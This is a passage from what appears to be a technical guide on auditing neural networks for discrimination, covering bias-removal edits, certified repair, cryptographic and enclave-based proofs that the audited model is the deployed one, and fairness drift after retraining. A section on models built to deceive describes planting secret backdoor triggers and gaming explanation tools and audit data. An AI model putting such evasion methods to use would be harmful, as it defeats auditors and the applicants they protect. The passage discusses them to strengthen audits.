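In the earlier two-unit example, s averages 0.9 in group A and 0.1 in group B. The edit sets s to the midpoint, 0.5, for everyone. The network that computes r − 2 + s then approves anyone whose r is at least 1.5, whatever their original s.

Karvonen and Marks could apply the edit only to the four open models, because it needs access to activations. It cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's, even though the directions came from invented scenarios that named or described each person. Nguyen and Tan (2025) had earlier halved racial bias in two smaller models with a related method, but it worked poorly when the prompt's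 format changed.

The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the component to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, and moving activations to the midpoint avoided this problem.

This is good evidence that the edit reduces unequal treatment in CV screening. Because it comes from the models' decisions rather than from probes, it doesn't show that the models stopped representing race, and Karvonen and Marks were not trying to erase every association with race or gender. Their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and they compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women. An employer that relies on the edit should test it with its own job advertisements.

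### Features that a person chooses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method that lets a person decide what to remove. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied heavily on gender. They then inspected the sparse-autoencoder features that most affected its answers and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task. This made the classifier much better at identifying occupations on balanced data, and the method required no biographies of male nurses or female professors.

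Karvonen, Marks and others soon turned SHIFT into an automated test of sparse autoencoders, in which a language model makes the judgments. But SHIFT has not proved dependable for realistic decisions. Ahsan and Wallace's removal of race-related features, described earlier, relied on the same kind of judgment and had little effect. For hiring, Karvonen and Marks used differences between group means instead. SHIFT remains attractive when nobody has data that separate the attribute from the task, but the person choosing features has to recognise a proxy from its description.

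### Changing the weights and proving the repair

ProF, the tool from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, changes the weights and then proves that some of the repair worked. It starts with 100 people from the training data and, for each one, considers everyone who counts as similar under the chosen definition of individual fairness.

ProF first computes interval bounds on the activations that each of these sets can produce just before the last layer. It trains the earlier layers to narrow those bounds, using a small sample of ordinary training data to preserve accuracy. A solver then searches for the smallest change to the last layer that puts each whole set on one side of the cut-off. Finding such a change also proves that every input in a set gets the same decision.

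Tighter bounds mean smaller changes to the network and less risk to its accuracy. The network used to explain interval bounds in the previous section shows this. Its output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden units. Under simple interval bounds, both units can reach 14 at once, so guaranteeing approval for everyone would require weakening both weights from −0.1 to about −0.036. ProF instead bounds each unit with a formula in the inputs, which preserves part of the link between the two units, so weights of about −0.051 are enough. The units actually never add up to more than 16, so weights of −0.0625 would be enough.

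The evaluation covered nine combinations of data set and protected attribute. The best competing method overall was GRFT, which trains the network to give similar outputs to pairs of people who had received different decisions.

| Average over nine combinations | Original | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair cases among the 100 people used for repair | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Unfair cases in the full data set | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
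| Unfair cases among 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | – | 3.32 | 2.27 |

ProF removed 95.93% of unfair cases in the full data sets and 93.16% among random inputs, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for GRFT. ProF took 18 seconds on average. Only the zero in the first row is proven, and the proof covers the 100 people and those similar to them. Four programs built to search for violations still found some in many of the repaired networks, on average 5% to 16% as many as before the repair.

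The comparison leaves out the simplest way to pass a strict fairness check, which is to set the first layer's weights on the protected field to zero. This might reduce accuracy more, but an auditor should ask the developer to try it. ProF is more useful when the definition includes a tolerance, because deleting the field does not stop a small difference in working hours from changing a decision. With such tolerances, ProF removed about 92% of unfair cases in the full data sets, compared with 69% for GRFT. Like the proofs in the previous section, its guarantee does not cover proxies.

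### Lost information and new settings

Critics of removal object that it throws away information a decision-maker may legitimately use. The theorem from He and colleagues partly supports them. If groups differ in how often they repay, hiding the group completely distorts the representation's information about repayment. But much of the damage in the experiments came from a poor method or the wrong target. TC-LEACE avoided most of LEACE's loss on the X-rays, and Simai and colleagues kept far more information about occupation than Obliviator did. The theoretical guarantee from Simai and colleagues assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute, which will rarely hold for race and postcode. They also warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness, and that incomplete erasure can create false confidence.

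Removal may also fail outside the setting where the developer fitted it. Medical imaging is the best test of this, because a model trained at one hospital is often used at others. Models can infer a patient's race from an X-ray, and they may use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied this in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including six chest X-ray data sets from around the world. Correcting for demographic shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings. This is a reason to favour removal, but a hospital still has to measure the error-rate gaps on its own patients.

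## Showing that the certified model is the one in use

An audit covers one set of weights, but applicants get their answers from whatever model the lender is running that day. A lender could show the auditor a fair network and use a more profitable one on customers. Black-box testing doesn't solve this, because someone who sees only answers can't be sure that the same model is answering the auditor and the customers. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, whereas people can act differently when they know they are being watched. This guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the model that customers get.

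### Hashes, commitments and logs

The simplest remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The auditor writes the hash in the certificate and can later ask for the weights in use and check that their hash matches. The hash should also cover the cut-off and the code that fills the input fields, because changing either can change decisions without changing the weights.

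Customers cannot make this check, because the lender will not give them the weights. A public commitment partly solves this problem. The lender combines the weights with a secret random number and publishes a hash of the two. The random number prevents someone who guesses the weights of a small network from confirming the guess by hashing them. According to *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a commitment must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the lender cannot later produce different weights that match it.

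A commitment fixes which model the lender is accountable for, but the lender could still use another. To help detect this, the lender can log each application, the answer and the model version that produced it. An auditor with the committed weights can then rerun old applications and compare the answers with the log. The lender could rewrite the log, so each customer can also send the auditor a hash of the application and the answer, which would not match a rewritten entry. But rerunning the applications still exposes the weights and the customers' data to the auditor.

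### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince an auditor that a calculation on secret numbers is correct without revealing the numbers. Many systems first turn the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if any step is false, a check at one point chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ will almost certainly expose it. The lender keeps the weights hidden by applying random masks to the values it reveals. But producing the proof can take thousands of times longer than the calculation itself.

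An earlier system could prove that a decision tree had been trained fairly. FairProof and OATH, both from 2024, were the first to produce such proofs of fairness for neural networks.

FairProof gives each applicant a personal certificate of individual fairness, in the form of a distance. Everyone whose permitted fields lie within that distance of the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their protected attributes. The toy network from the first section approved an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1. Suppose that its first unit also subtracts 0.5 for members of group B. The applicant's output is then 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Near this applicant, the output changes by at most √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 per unit of distance. The nearest refusal is therefore 1 / 3.6 = 0.28 away in group A and 0.14 away in group B, so the certificate is 0.14. In a larger network, FairProof has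 to search outwards through the regions where different units are on or off, and prove each step of the search. Yadav and colleagues left the commitment itself to existing tools.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) instead proves that the parity gap is below a public limit. The lender first commits to the model and proves that the gap is below the limit on a data set it chooses. It then answers customers, who send the auditor hashes as described above. Each answer takes about a quarter of a second. Later, the lender proves that the gap was also below the limit among the real customers, and the auditor picks some of their requests at random. For each one, the lender must prove that the committed model gave the recorded answer and that the record matches the customer's hash.

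Checking a sample is enough because a lender can shift the measured gap by ε only by falsifying at least a share ε/2 of one group's records. If the auditor checks ν requests from each group, the chance of missing all the false ones is at most:

(1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 checks per group, a lender who hides one percentage point of the gap has about a five in a billion chance of going undetected. The chance is just under 1% for a lender who hides a quarter of a point. The method assumes that the lender cannot invent customers, and it requires a record of every customer's group.

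Two later systems handle larger networks, but each proves less than a reader might expect from its headline figures. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's weights and published statistics about each group to calculate how far each layer could widen the difference between the groups. This gives an upper limit on the parity gap without running the network on anyone. The limit is very loose. A gap cannot exceed 1, but a network with a measured gap of 0.007 got a limit of 54.79. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a score for comparing networks of the same design. It can mislead when the designs differ. A credit network with a gap of 0.014 scored 301, while an income network with a gap of 0.138 scored 98.

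In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) built PANDA, which proves that bounds like those in the section on verification are correct. They tested it mainly on robustness around single inputs. Its one fairness test used FairProof's small income network and took 35 seconds, about half of FairProof's time. The timings leave out the masking that hides the weights, which Zhong and colleagues expect to add little time.

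| System | What it proves | Largest network | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Same decision for everyone close to one applicant, in any group | Two hidden layers, with 8 and 2 units | 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per applicant, plus 0.7 to 3.6 minutes of preparation |
| OATH | Parity gap below a limit among real customers | 130 weights tested; 42.5 million estimated | 0.006 seconds per request for the small network and 9.7 for the large one, averaged over a million requests |
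| FairZK | A score that limits the parity gap | 47 million weights | 343 seconds per model |
| PANDA | Same answer for everything close to one input | 2.9 million weights | 3.8 to 5.6 minutes per input |

Language models are much harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a test of 1,000 pairs of applications would take about three weeks.

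### Audits inside secure hardware

A secure enclave gives a similar assurance with less computation. It is a sealed environment inside a processor, which encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. In a process called remote attestation, the chip uses this secret to sign a hash of all the software in the enclave, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. A lender and an auditor who distrust each other can both inspect the software and confirm the hash. The lender then sends in the weights, and the auditor sends in the test.

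In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that Google was not allowed to see. They cite earlier work that puts the extra computing overhead at under 5%. They say the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the outside testers had to trust the chip maker not to help Google. The enclave shut down after the test, so the pilot did not show which model Google's customers use.

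Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that makes this connection. An enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed result, with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, in a public log. Customers then send their requests to a model in another enclave, which runs only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the request, the model and the audit result.

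Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors. It cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on the same kind of processor without an enclave. At their prices, it would cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics processor, the usual hardware for such models, and it produced fewer than 2 tokens a second instead of 202. They expect a version on secure graphics processors to cost about five times as much as an ordinary one. The tests covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic language, but an auditor could use the same design to compare pairs of job applications.

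Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware and the list of approved hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the list must be up to date, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on enclaves. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that if outsiders cannot see the program, a matching hash shows only that some program with that hash is running, not how it behaves. Imamura proposes running automated checks on the source code inside an enclave and signing a record that ties the results to the finished program.

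### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof can establish the wrong property. For example, OATH lets the lender reduce the parity gap by setting a separate cut-off for each group, so a network with a valid OATH proof may still fail individual fairness.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) also showed that an owner who knows the audit data in advance can build a model that passes on those data and fails elsewhere. One model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and under 30% accurate on new data from the same source. The same weakness affects fairness audits. Proving that training followed the declared procedure does not help, because the owner chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed. FairProof and OATH were not among the six, because both check the model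 on real customers' requests. For other schemes, the remedy is for the owner to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test data, which nobody should reuse for a second audit.

### Models built to deceive

An owner acting in bad faith can also mislead an auditor who looks inside the model. Some audits rely on explanation tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race, but two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, mostly attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. An auditor should therefore never accept such an explanation as proof that a network ignores race.

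In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant behaviour in a network that is triggered by a secret pattern in the input and that no efficient test can detect. An auditor who searches a supplied network and finds nothing therefore can't rule out such behaviour. Wurm notes that the theorem is about a particular way of planting it. The theorem doesn't show that every planted behaviour is undetectable, or that lenders plant any.

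An auditor could try to prove the property for every input instead of searching for a pattern. A sound verifier would never certify a network in which a secret pattern made the protected field matter. But if the theorem applies, no fast verifier can both certify the networks without a planted pattern and reject those with one, so the auditor should expect many undecided results. Wurm also describes a narrower method, by Pham and Sun, that can certify that no pattern of a given shape works more often than a stated rate.

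Controlling the training is a stronger safeguard. If the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, trains the network on data and code that both sides have inspected, the owner has far less opportunity to plant anything. Enclaves could help, because Schnabl and colleagues' design can also sign a record of how one model was made from another, including by fine-tuning.

The auditor can also ask for a repair that works whether or not anyone has found a problem. One such repair is to set the first layer's weights on the protected field to zero, as in the previous section. In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that it is sometimes possible to remove planted behaviour without finding it. Their method requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, and loan repayment may not follow one.

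### The cost of changing the model

Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the certificate no longer matches the model. This exposes a provider who changes a model but keeps its name. However, a tiny correction and retraining from scratch both break the match, and the hash cannot be used to tell them apart.

Each new version of a model needs a new commitment and a new proof. With FairZK, this takes about six minutes of computing for its largest network. OATH's first stage took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes for simple models, but the estimates for the network with 42.5 million weights imply 535 seconds for each of 10,358 test cases, or 64 days in total. A lender who retrained that network every month would need several machines to finish each proof before the next version was ready.

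Compression raises the same problem because it also changes the weights. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave can sign a record that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they suggest that an audit of the compressed model can then replace an audit of the original. That is risky for fairness because the two models do not always give the same answers. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%. The auditor should therefore test the exact version customers will use.

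## How models change after an audit, and what happens to their biases

A changed hash does not show whether the new version of a model discriminates. Models change in several ways. Many owners retrain on a schedule, fitting new weights to data that include recent cases. Some systems learn online, adjusting their weights after every case. A developer can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller data set for a new task. If a company rents its model, the provider may be able to replace it without the company's consent. The people a model judges can also change while the model stays the same.

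### A fixed model and a changing population

The postcode network from the first section approves only people in the North. Its parity gap was 20 points because 300 of the 500 people in group A lived there, compared with 200 of the 500 in group B. If 50 members of group A move from the South to the North, the gap grows to 70% − 40% = 30 points. If 50 members of group B move instead, it falls to 10 points. The weights and the hash stay the same in both cases, and a proof that the group field never changes a decision stays valid because it covers every possible applicant.

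*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) classifies such changes by which part of the data changes. Demographic shift is a change in the mix of protected groups, and label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, such as the share of applicants who would repay. Covariate shift is a change in other characteristics, such as income.

Concept erasure can also stop working without any change to the weights, because LEACE equalises the group averages only for the people in its fitting data. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, and the groups' averages differ by 2 on the first and are equal on the second. LEACE then gives everyone the same value on the first unit and leaves the second unchanged. If the groups' averages among later applicants differ by 0.5 on the second unit, a linear probe can again predict the group better than chance.

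Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked changes of this kind in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days, then evaluated the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covered 1.74 million operations. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and did not use the patient's race as an input.

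When the models were not updated, the accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three. The gap between Black and white patients grew in the pneumonia model, where accuracy fell faster for Black patients, but gaps by race stayed stable in the readmission model. Davis and colleagues call such changes fairness drift.

They also ran a second version of each model and updated it whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes. Over the ten years, they updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Updating the readmission model brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to nearly its original size. Updates slowed the gap's growth in the mortality model and made no difference to it in the pneumonia model. They also made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and white patients, but did not close the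 gap that had opened between them.

In one case, updating the pneumonia model left a wider gap than keeping it frozen. The frozen model's risk estimates had become less reliable for men, which narrowed the gap with women. The updates corrected the estimates for men more than those for women, so the gap returned. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so an update fitted to all patients mostly fits men. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, a paper mainly about statistical tests for such changes, Ceross and Zhu (2026) warn that a gap can shrink because one group's results get worse. An auditor should therefore look at each group's figures as well as the difference between them.

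These updates only rescaled the risk that the model had calculated, without retraining the trees. An update can therefore change the gaps between groups even if it alters only the model's last step.

### Retraining on new data

Full retraining can change much more, because the model can learn any correlation in the new data. Suppose a lender starts advertising through an app that is popular with one ethnic group, and a few of the first customers default. The next version of the network may give lower scores to applications that come through the app. The auditor could not have found this proxy for ethnicity, because it did not exist at the time of the audit.

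A retrained model can also treat people differently for no good reason, because retraining selects one of many models with similar accuracy. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) found that such models gave different predictions in roughly 20% to 32% of cases.

Their study used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. A logistic regression predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar. Bilionis and colleagues divided the patients into six batches by date and compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch alone, retraining on all past data, and retraining on a random subset of past data about as large as one batch. The table gives the average gap in true-positive rates, in percentage points:

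| Protected attribute | No retraining | Latest batch | Random subset | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps. Their figures support this for age, education and income, but not for sex, where retraining on the latest batch gave the smallest gap of any policy. For the other three attributes, the random subset gave smaller gaps than the latest batch with about the same amount of data, so drawing on a longer period seems to have helped. Never retraining gave the largest gaps for sex and education.

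Retraining could also change the predictions for individual patients, with up to 7% flipping between one version and the next. Predictions flipped frequently for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. These were simple models with modest accuracy (AUCs of about 0.6), so the exact numbers are unlikely to hold for a deep network. But an audit that compares only group averages would miss the flips in any model.

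### Three rounds of lending

Retraining is riskier when the model's own decisions determine what data it gets next. Suppose the 1,000 applicants from the postcode example, 500 in each district, apply for a loan in each of three rounds. After every round, the lender retrains the network on all its past loans. The network learns to approve applicants from a district if at least 75% of past loans there were repaid.

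In the first round, the network approves everyone. In the North, 400 people repay, but only 350 do in the South, where a factory has closed for a few months. The factory then reopens, and from the second round on, 400 people in each district would repay.

| Round | Districts approved | Repaid in the North | Repaid in the South | Rate on record afterwards, North and South | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
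| 1 | Both | 400 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 80% and 70% | 0 points |
| 2 | North only | 400 of 500 | No loans | 80% and 70% | 20 points |
| 3 | North only | 400 of 500 | No loans | 80% and 70% | 20 points |

An auditor would have found no parity gap in the first round. By the second round the gap is 20 points, and it stays there because the lender never learns that people in the South would now repay. If the lender had kept lending in the South for one more round, its records there would have shown 750 repayments out of 1,000, or 75%, and the network would have kept approving applicants from both districts. Meanwhile, the share of all loans repaid rises from 75% in the first round to 80% in the second, so anyone who watches only that figure will think the retraining worked.

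One remedy is to lend to a small random sample of the people the network would refuse, which keeps the records up to date at some cost. Another is to retrain more cautiously. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) studies models whose decisions change their own future data, and adds a penalty that prevents drastic changes to the model from one round to the next. In this example, delaying retraining by one round would have been enough, though a lender usually can't know that a bad year is temporary.

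### Online learning and forgetting

A model that learns online can undo a repair within a single case. Suppose a lender sets the weight on the protected field to zero in a simple scoring model but leaves the field in place, and the model then changes each weight after every loan by this rule:

new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (outcome − score) × input

A member of group A, whose field is 1, has a score of 0.4 and repays, which counts as an outcome of 1. The weight on the field moves from 0 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06. Group membership now decides the loan for anyone whose other fields give a score less than 0.06 below the cut-off. The lender can prevent this by deleting the field or by holding its weight at zero during training. Neither precaution works for a proxy that the network computes from several permitted fields, because the weights used to compute the proxy also serve other purposes.

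This is an example of a wider problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on new cases changes the weights to reduce the error on those cases, and nothing in the usual procedure protects what the old weights did well. If the developer imposed a fairness constraint during the original training but leaves it out of the updates, the model can stop satisfying it, just as it can lose any other skill.

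In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) measured how further training affected bias in a network that detects faked photographs of faces. They trained it on 11 data sets in the order these became public, then tested it again on the first. Their bias measure combines gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, and runs from 0 (equal treatment) to 1 (the worst case). Across skin tones, it was 0.119 after the first data set. It rose to 0.445 when each round of training used only the newest data, but ended at 0.115 when the researchers kept all the earlier data and trained on everything together.

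Keeping all past data is expensive and may conflict with privacy rules, so researchers have developed methods that limit forgetting without storing that data. One such method, SOYO, ended with an average accuracy of 93% over all 11 data sets. But its error-rate gap across skin tones was 0.231, and its gap in overall accuracy was 0.547, worse than the 0.414 from training on the newest data alone. A developer who checks only that an updated model is still accurate would miss these gaps.

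SOYO has to match each photograph to the part of the model trained on similar fakes. It did so correctly for fewer than half of the photographs of people with darker skin and for 50% to 60% of those with lighter skin. Darker skin was more common in the training data, so a shortage of examples alone does not explain the gap. The experiment shows that fairness can decay under continued training. It does not show that a deliberate repair comes undone, because Das and colleagues did not remove any bias from the detector before the updates.

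### Whether a removal survives fine-tuning

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, show how something removed from a network can come back. They trained two-layer networks, small enough to read the weights directly, to recognise several logical conditions, such as "these four inputs are all true". They then removed one condition and continued training on examples of the others.

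How often the unwanted condition came back depended on how researchers removed it. It came back in 46% of runs after they trained the network in reverse on examples of the condition, and in 83% after they trained a copy to be better at the condition and subtracted the resulting change in weights. When they trained a fresh network to imitate the old one on data without the condition, it never came back unless they then trained the new network on the condition alone.

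The first two methods had hardly changed the weights. They suppressed the condition but left most of its structure in place. Because the network had learned the conditions together, further training on the others moved the weights back along almost exactly the same path. These networks are far simpler than one that processes loan applications, and a logical condition is much more clearly defined than race. Still, the finding gives auditors a good reason to ask how far a removal moved the weights. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators, where several removal methods worked at first but became less effective after fine-tuning.

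Karvonen and Marks's method edits a model's activations by removing a fixed direction, measured in one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes the model's representations, and race may lie along a somewhat different direction afterwards, so the developer should measure the direction again.

Experiments on social bias in language models give mixed results, and they suggest that forgetting can remove stereotypes as well as safeguards. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies the biases in the fine-tuning data. In *GRADIEND* (2025), a debiased GPT-2 lost the benefit after fine-tuning, but DistilBERT, another small model, kept it. Fine-tuning on a language puzzle reduced measured bias by itself in most of the other models in that experiment. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) also found that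 training on a series of new tasks lowered one language model's measured bias but left another's at 60% to 61%.

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to an audit. They trained three language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. For Llama-3.1, the average difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.560 to 0.059. They then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment and credit risk, and compared them with models fine-tuned without the debiasing. The debiased models had smaller gaps between women and men in 23 of 27 comparisons.

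Most of the improvements were small, however. Llama's parity gap fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 points on the income data, and it rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points on the German credit data. The stereotype in the model's answers probably had little to do with its predictions. Fine-tuning might instead have restored the stereotype, but the change on the income data was just as small without fine-tuning. In a second experiment, Arzaghi and colleagues left the language models' weights alone and trained a simple classifier on their representations, and Llama's parity gap on that data fell from 30.2 to 29.9 points.

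The safest order is to fine-tune first and remove the bias last. *GRADIEND* recommends this order to keep the effect of the removal, though it slightly reduces performance in some cases. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also reduced bias in models that were already fine-tuned. But the developer then has to repeat the removal for every task, and the auditor has to repeat the check.

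### When a provider changes the model

A company that rents a language model sends requests to a name, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", and the provider controls what runs behind that name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new filter. In product drift, the provider withdraws the model or replaces it. For instance, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026.

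A hash of the weights would expose a replacement, if the provider allowed anyone to check it, but would still match after version drift.

Facchini tested how long an audit of a rented model stays accurate. Models from five providers read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and their names indicated their gender and origin. Half had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half less prestigious universities in the same three countries. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to the models in total.

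Of the four models in the first audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, but the pattern of effects had changed, and chance alone would produce so large a difference only 0.5% of the time. The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. Founders with French names had received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names, and this advantage disappeared. The evidence is stronger for a change in the whole pattern than for a change in any one effect. With only 36 names, no single change remained significant under the stricter test, which treats the names as a sample.

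The successors also favoured elite founders. The advantage was positive in all 16 runs, and in a further test with six pitches it was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, but its size and form varied. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only €9,000 more. An auditor who kept checking only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

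Facchini also read the providers' documents to see how much warning a customer gets:

| Company | Stated notice before withdrawing a standard model | What happened in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No withdrawal of the tested model |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is on record |
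| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

No contract guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Providers state their notice periods in documentation they can edit, and both companies that promised six months' notice gave three months. All of these periods are shorter than the year New York allows between bias audits of a hiring tool.

From these results, Facchini developed a theory of "evidence anchoring". How long an audit remains good evidence depends on whether the bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of similar models, and on whether the accountable company or an outside provider controls changes to the model. If the bias belongs to the class and a provider controls the changes, the bias persists after the audit is out of date. Facchini proposes either auditing the class across successive models or requiring providers to give notice of changes, keep fixed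 versions stable and identify the model in every response. A lender that runs an open model on its own computers does not have this problem, because it decides when the model changes.

The study's main effect concerns elite education, which is not a protected attribute and which an investor might have good reason to value. Facchini formed the theory and three of the four hypotheses after collecting the data from the first two audits, so those data can illustrate the theory but not test it independently. The cause of GPT-4.1's change is unknown because the 2025 responses do not record which model answered, and an auditor cannot tell from outputs alone whether the provider added a new filter or silently replaced the model.

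Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so it is also unclear how much the results vary between runs. GPT-4.1's elite advantage was almost the same five weeks later, at 0.38, which suggests that the fall over the year was real. But Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. That change was larger than GPT-4.1's over a year.

Auditing a whole class of models is harder to justify for protected attributes than for education. Female founders had an advantage in all 16 runs, but its size ranged from 0.07 to 0.54 standard deviations. The effects of origin were much less stable, as the French names show, and each origin group had only three names per gender. An auditor who relied on a class-wide result for ethnic origin could therefore be wrong about the direction of the bias as well as its size.

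## Testing whether an update kept the model fair

An auditor who has approved one version of a model can handle later versions by repeating the whole audit, comparing the old and new versions on the same people, approving a range of updates in advance, requiring a training method that keeps the network fair, or monitoring the model's decisions in use.

| Option | What the auditor examines | When the answer comes |
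|---|---|---|
| Repeat the internal audit | Weights and activations of the new version | Before release |
| Compare versions | Outputs of both versions on the same people | Before release or at a later review |
| Approve updates in advance | Outputs of the current version, and the models the owner might switch to | Before the update exists |
| Control the training | Starting weights and the training procedure | Before and during training |
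| Monitor | Decisions about real applicants | After the decisions have affected people |

Only the internal audit and the control of training look inside the network. The other three methods work from outputs.

### What an internal re-check has to repeat

How much the auditor has to repeat depends on which layers changed, and hashing each layer separately shows which ones did. In the two-unit network from the section on probes, the last layer ignored s, the unit that tracks group membership. If fine-tuning changes only that layer, so that it now uses s, the auditor has to repeat the intervention and the proof, but not the probe.

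If earlier layers changed, the auditor has to run the test applications through the network again and train new probes, with new shuffled-label controls. The old probe is unreliable because retraining can change where the network encodes the attribute. If the two units swapped roles, a probe that reads s might fall to chance even though the group could be predicted from the other unit. Differences between group means, sparse autoencoders and erasure formulas also have to be redone, because they were computed with the old weights. The auditor has to search for proxies again as well, since retraining can create new ones.

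The verifier has to run again after any change to the model, since a proof covers one exact set of weights and proofs over a range of weights are much harder. A sensible first step is to rerun every pair of applicants that exposed discrimination in an earlier version. This takes seconds, and one failure is enough to show that the new version discriminates. Passing is much weaker evidence that it is fair, because the developer may have trained it on those pairs.

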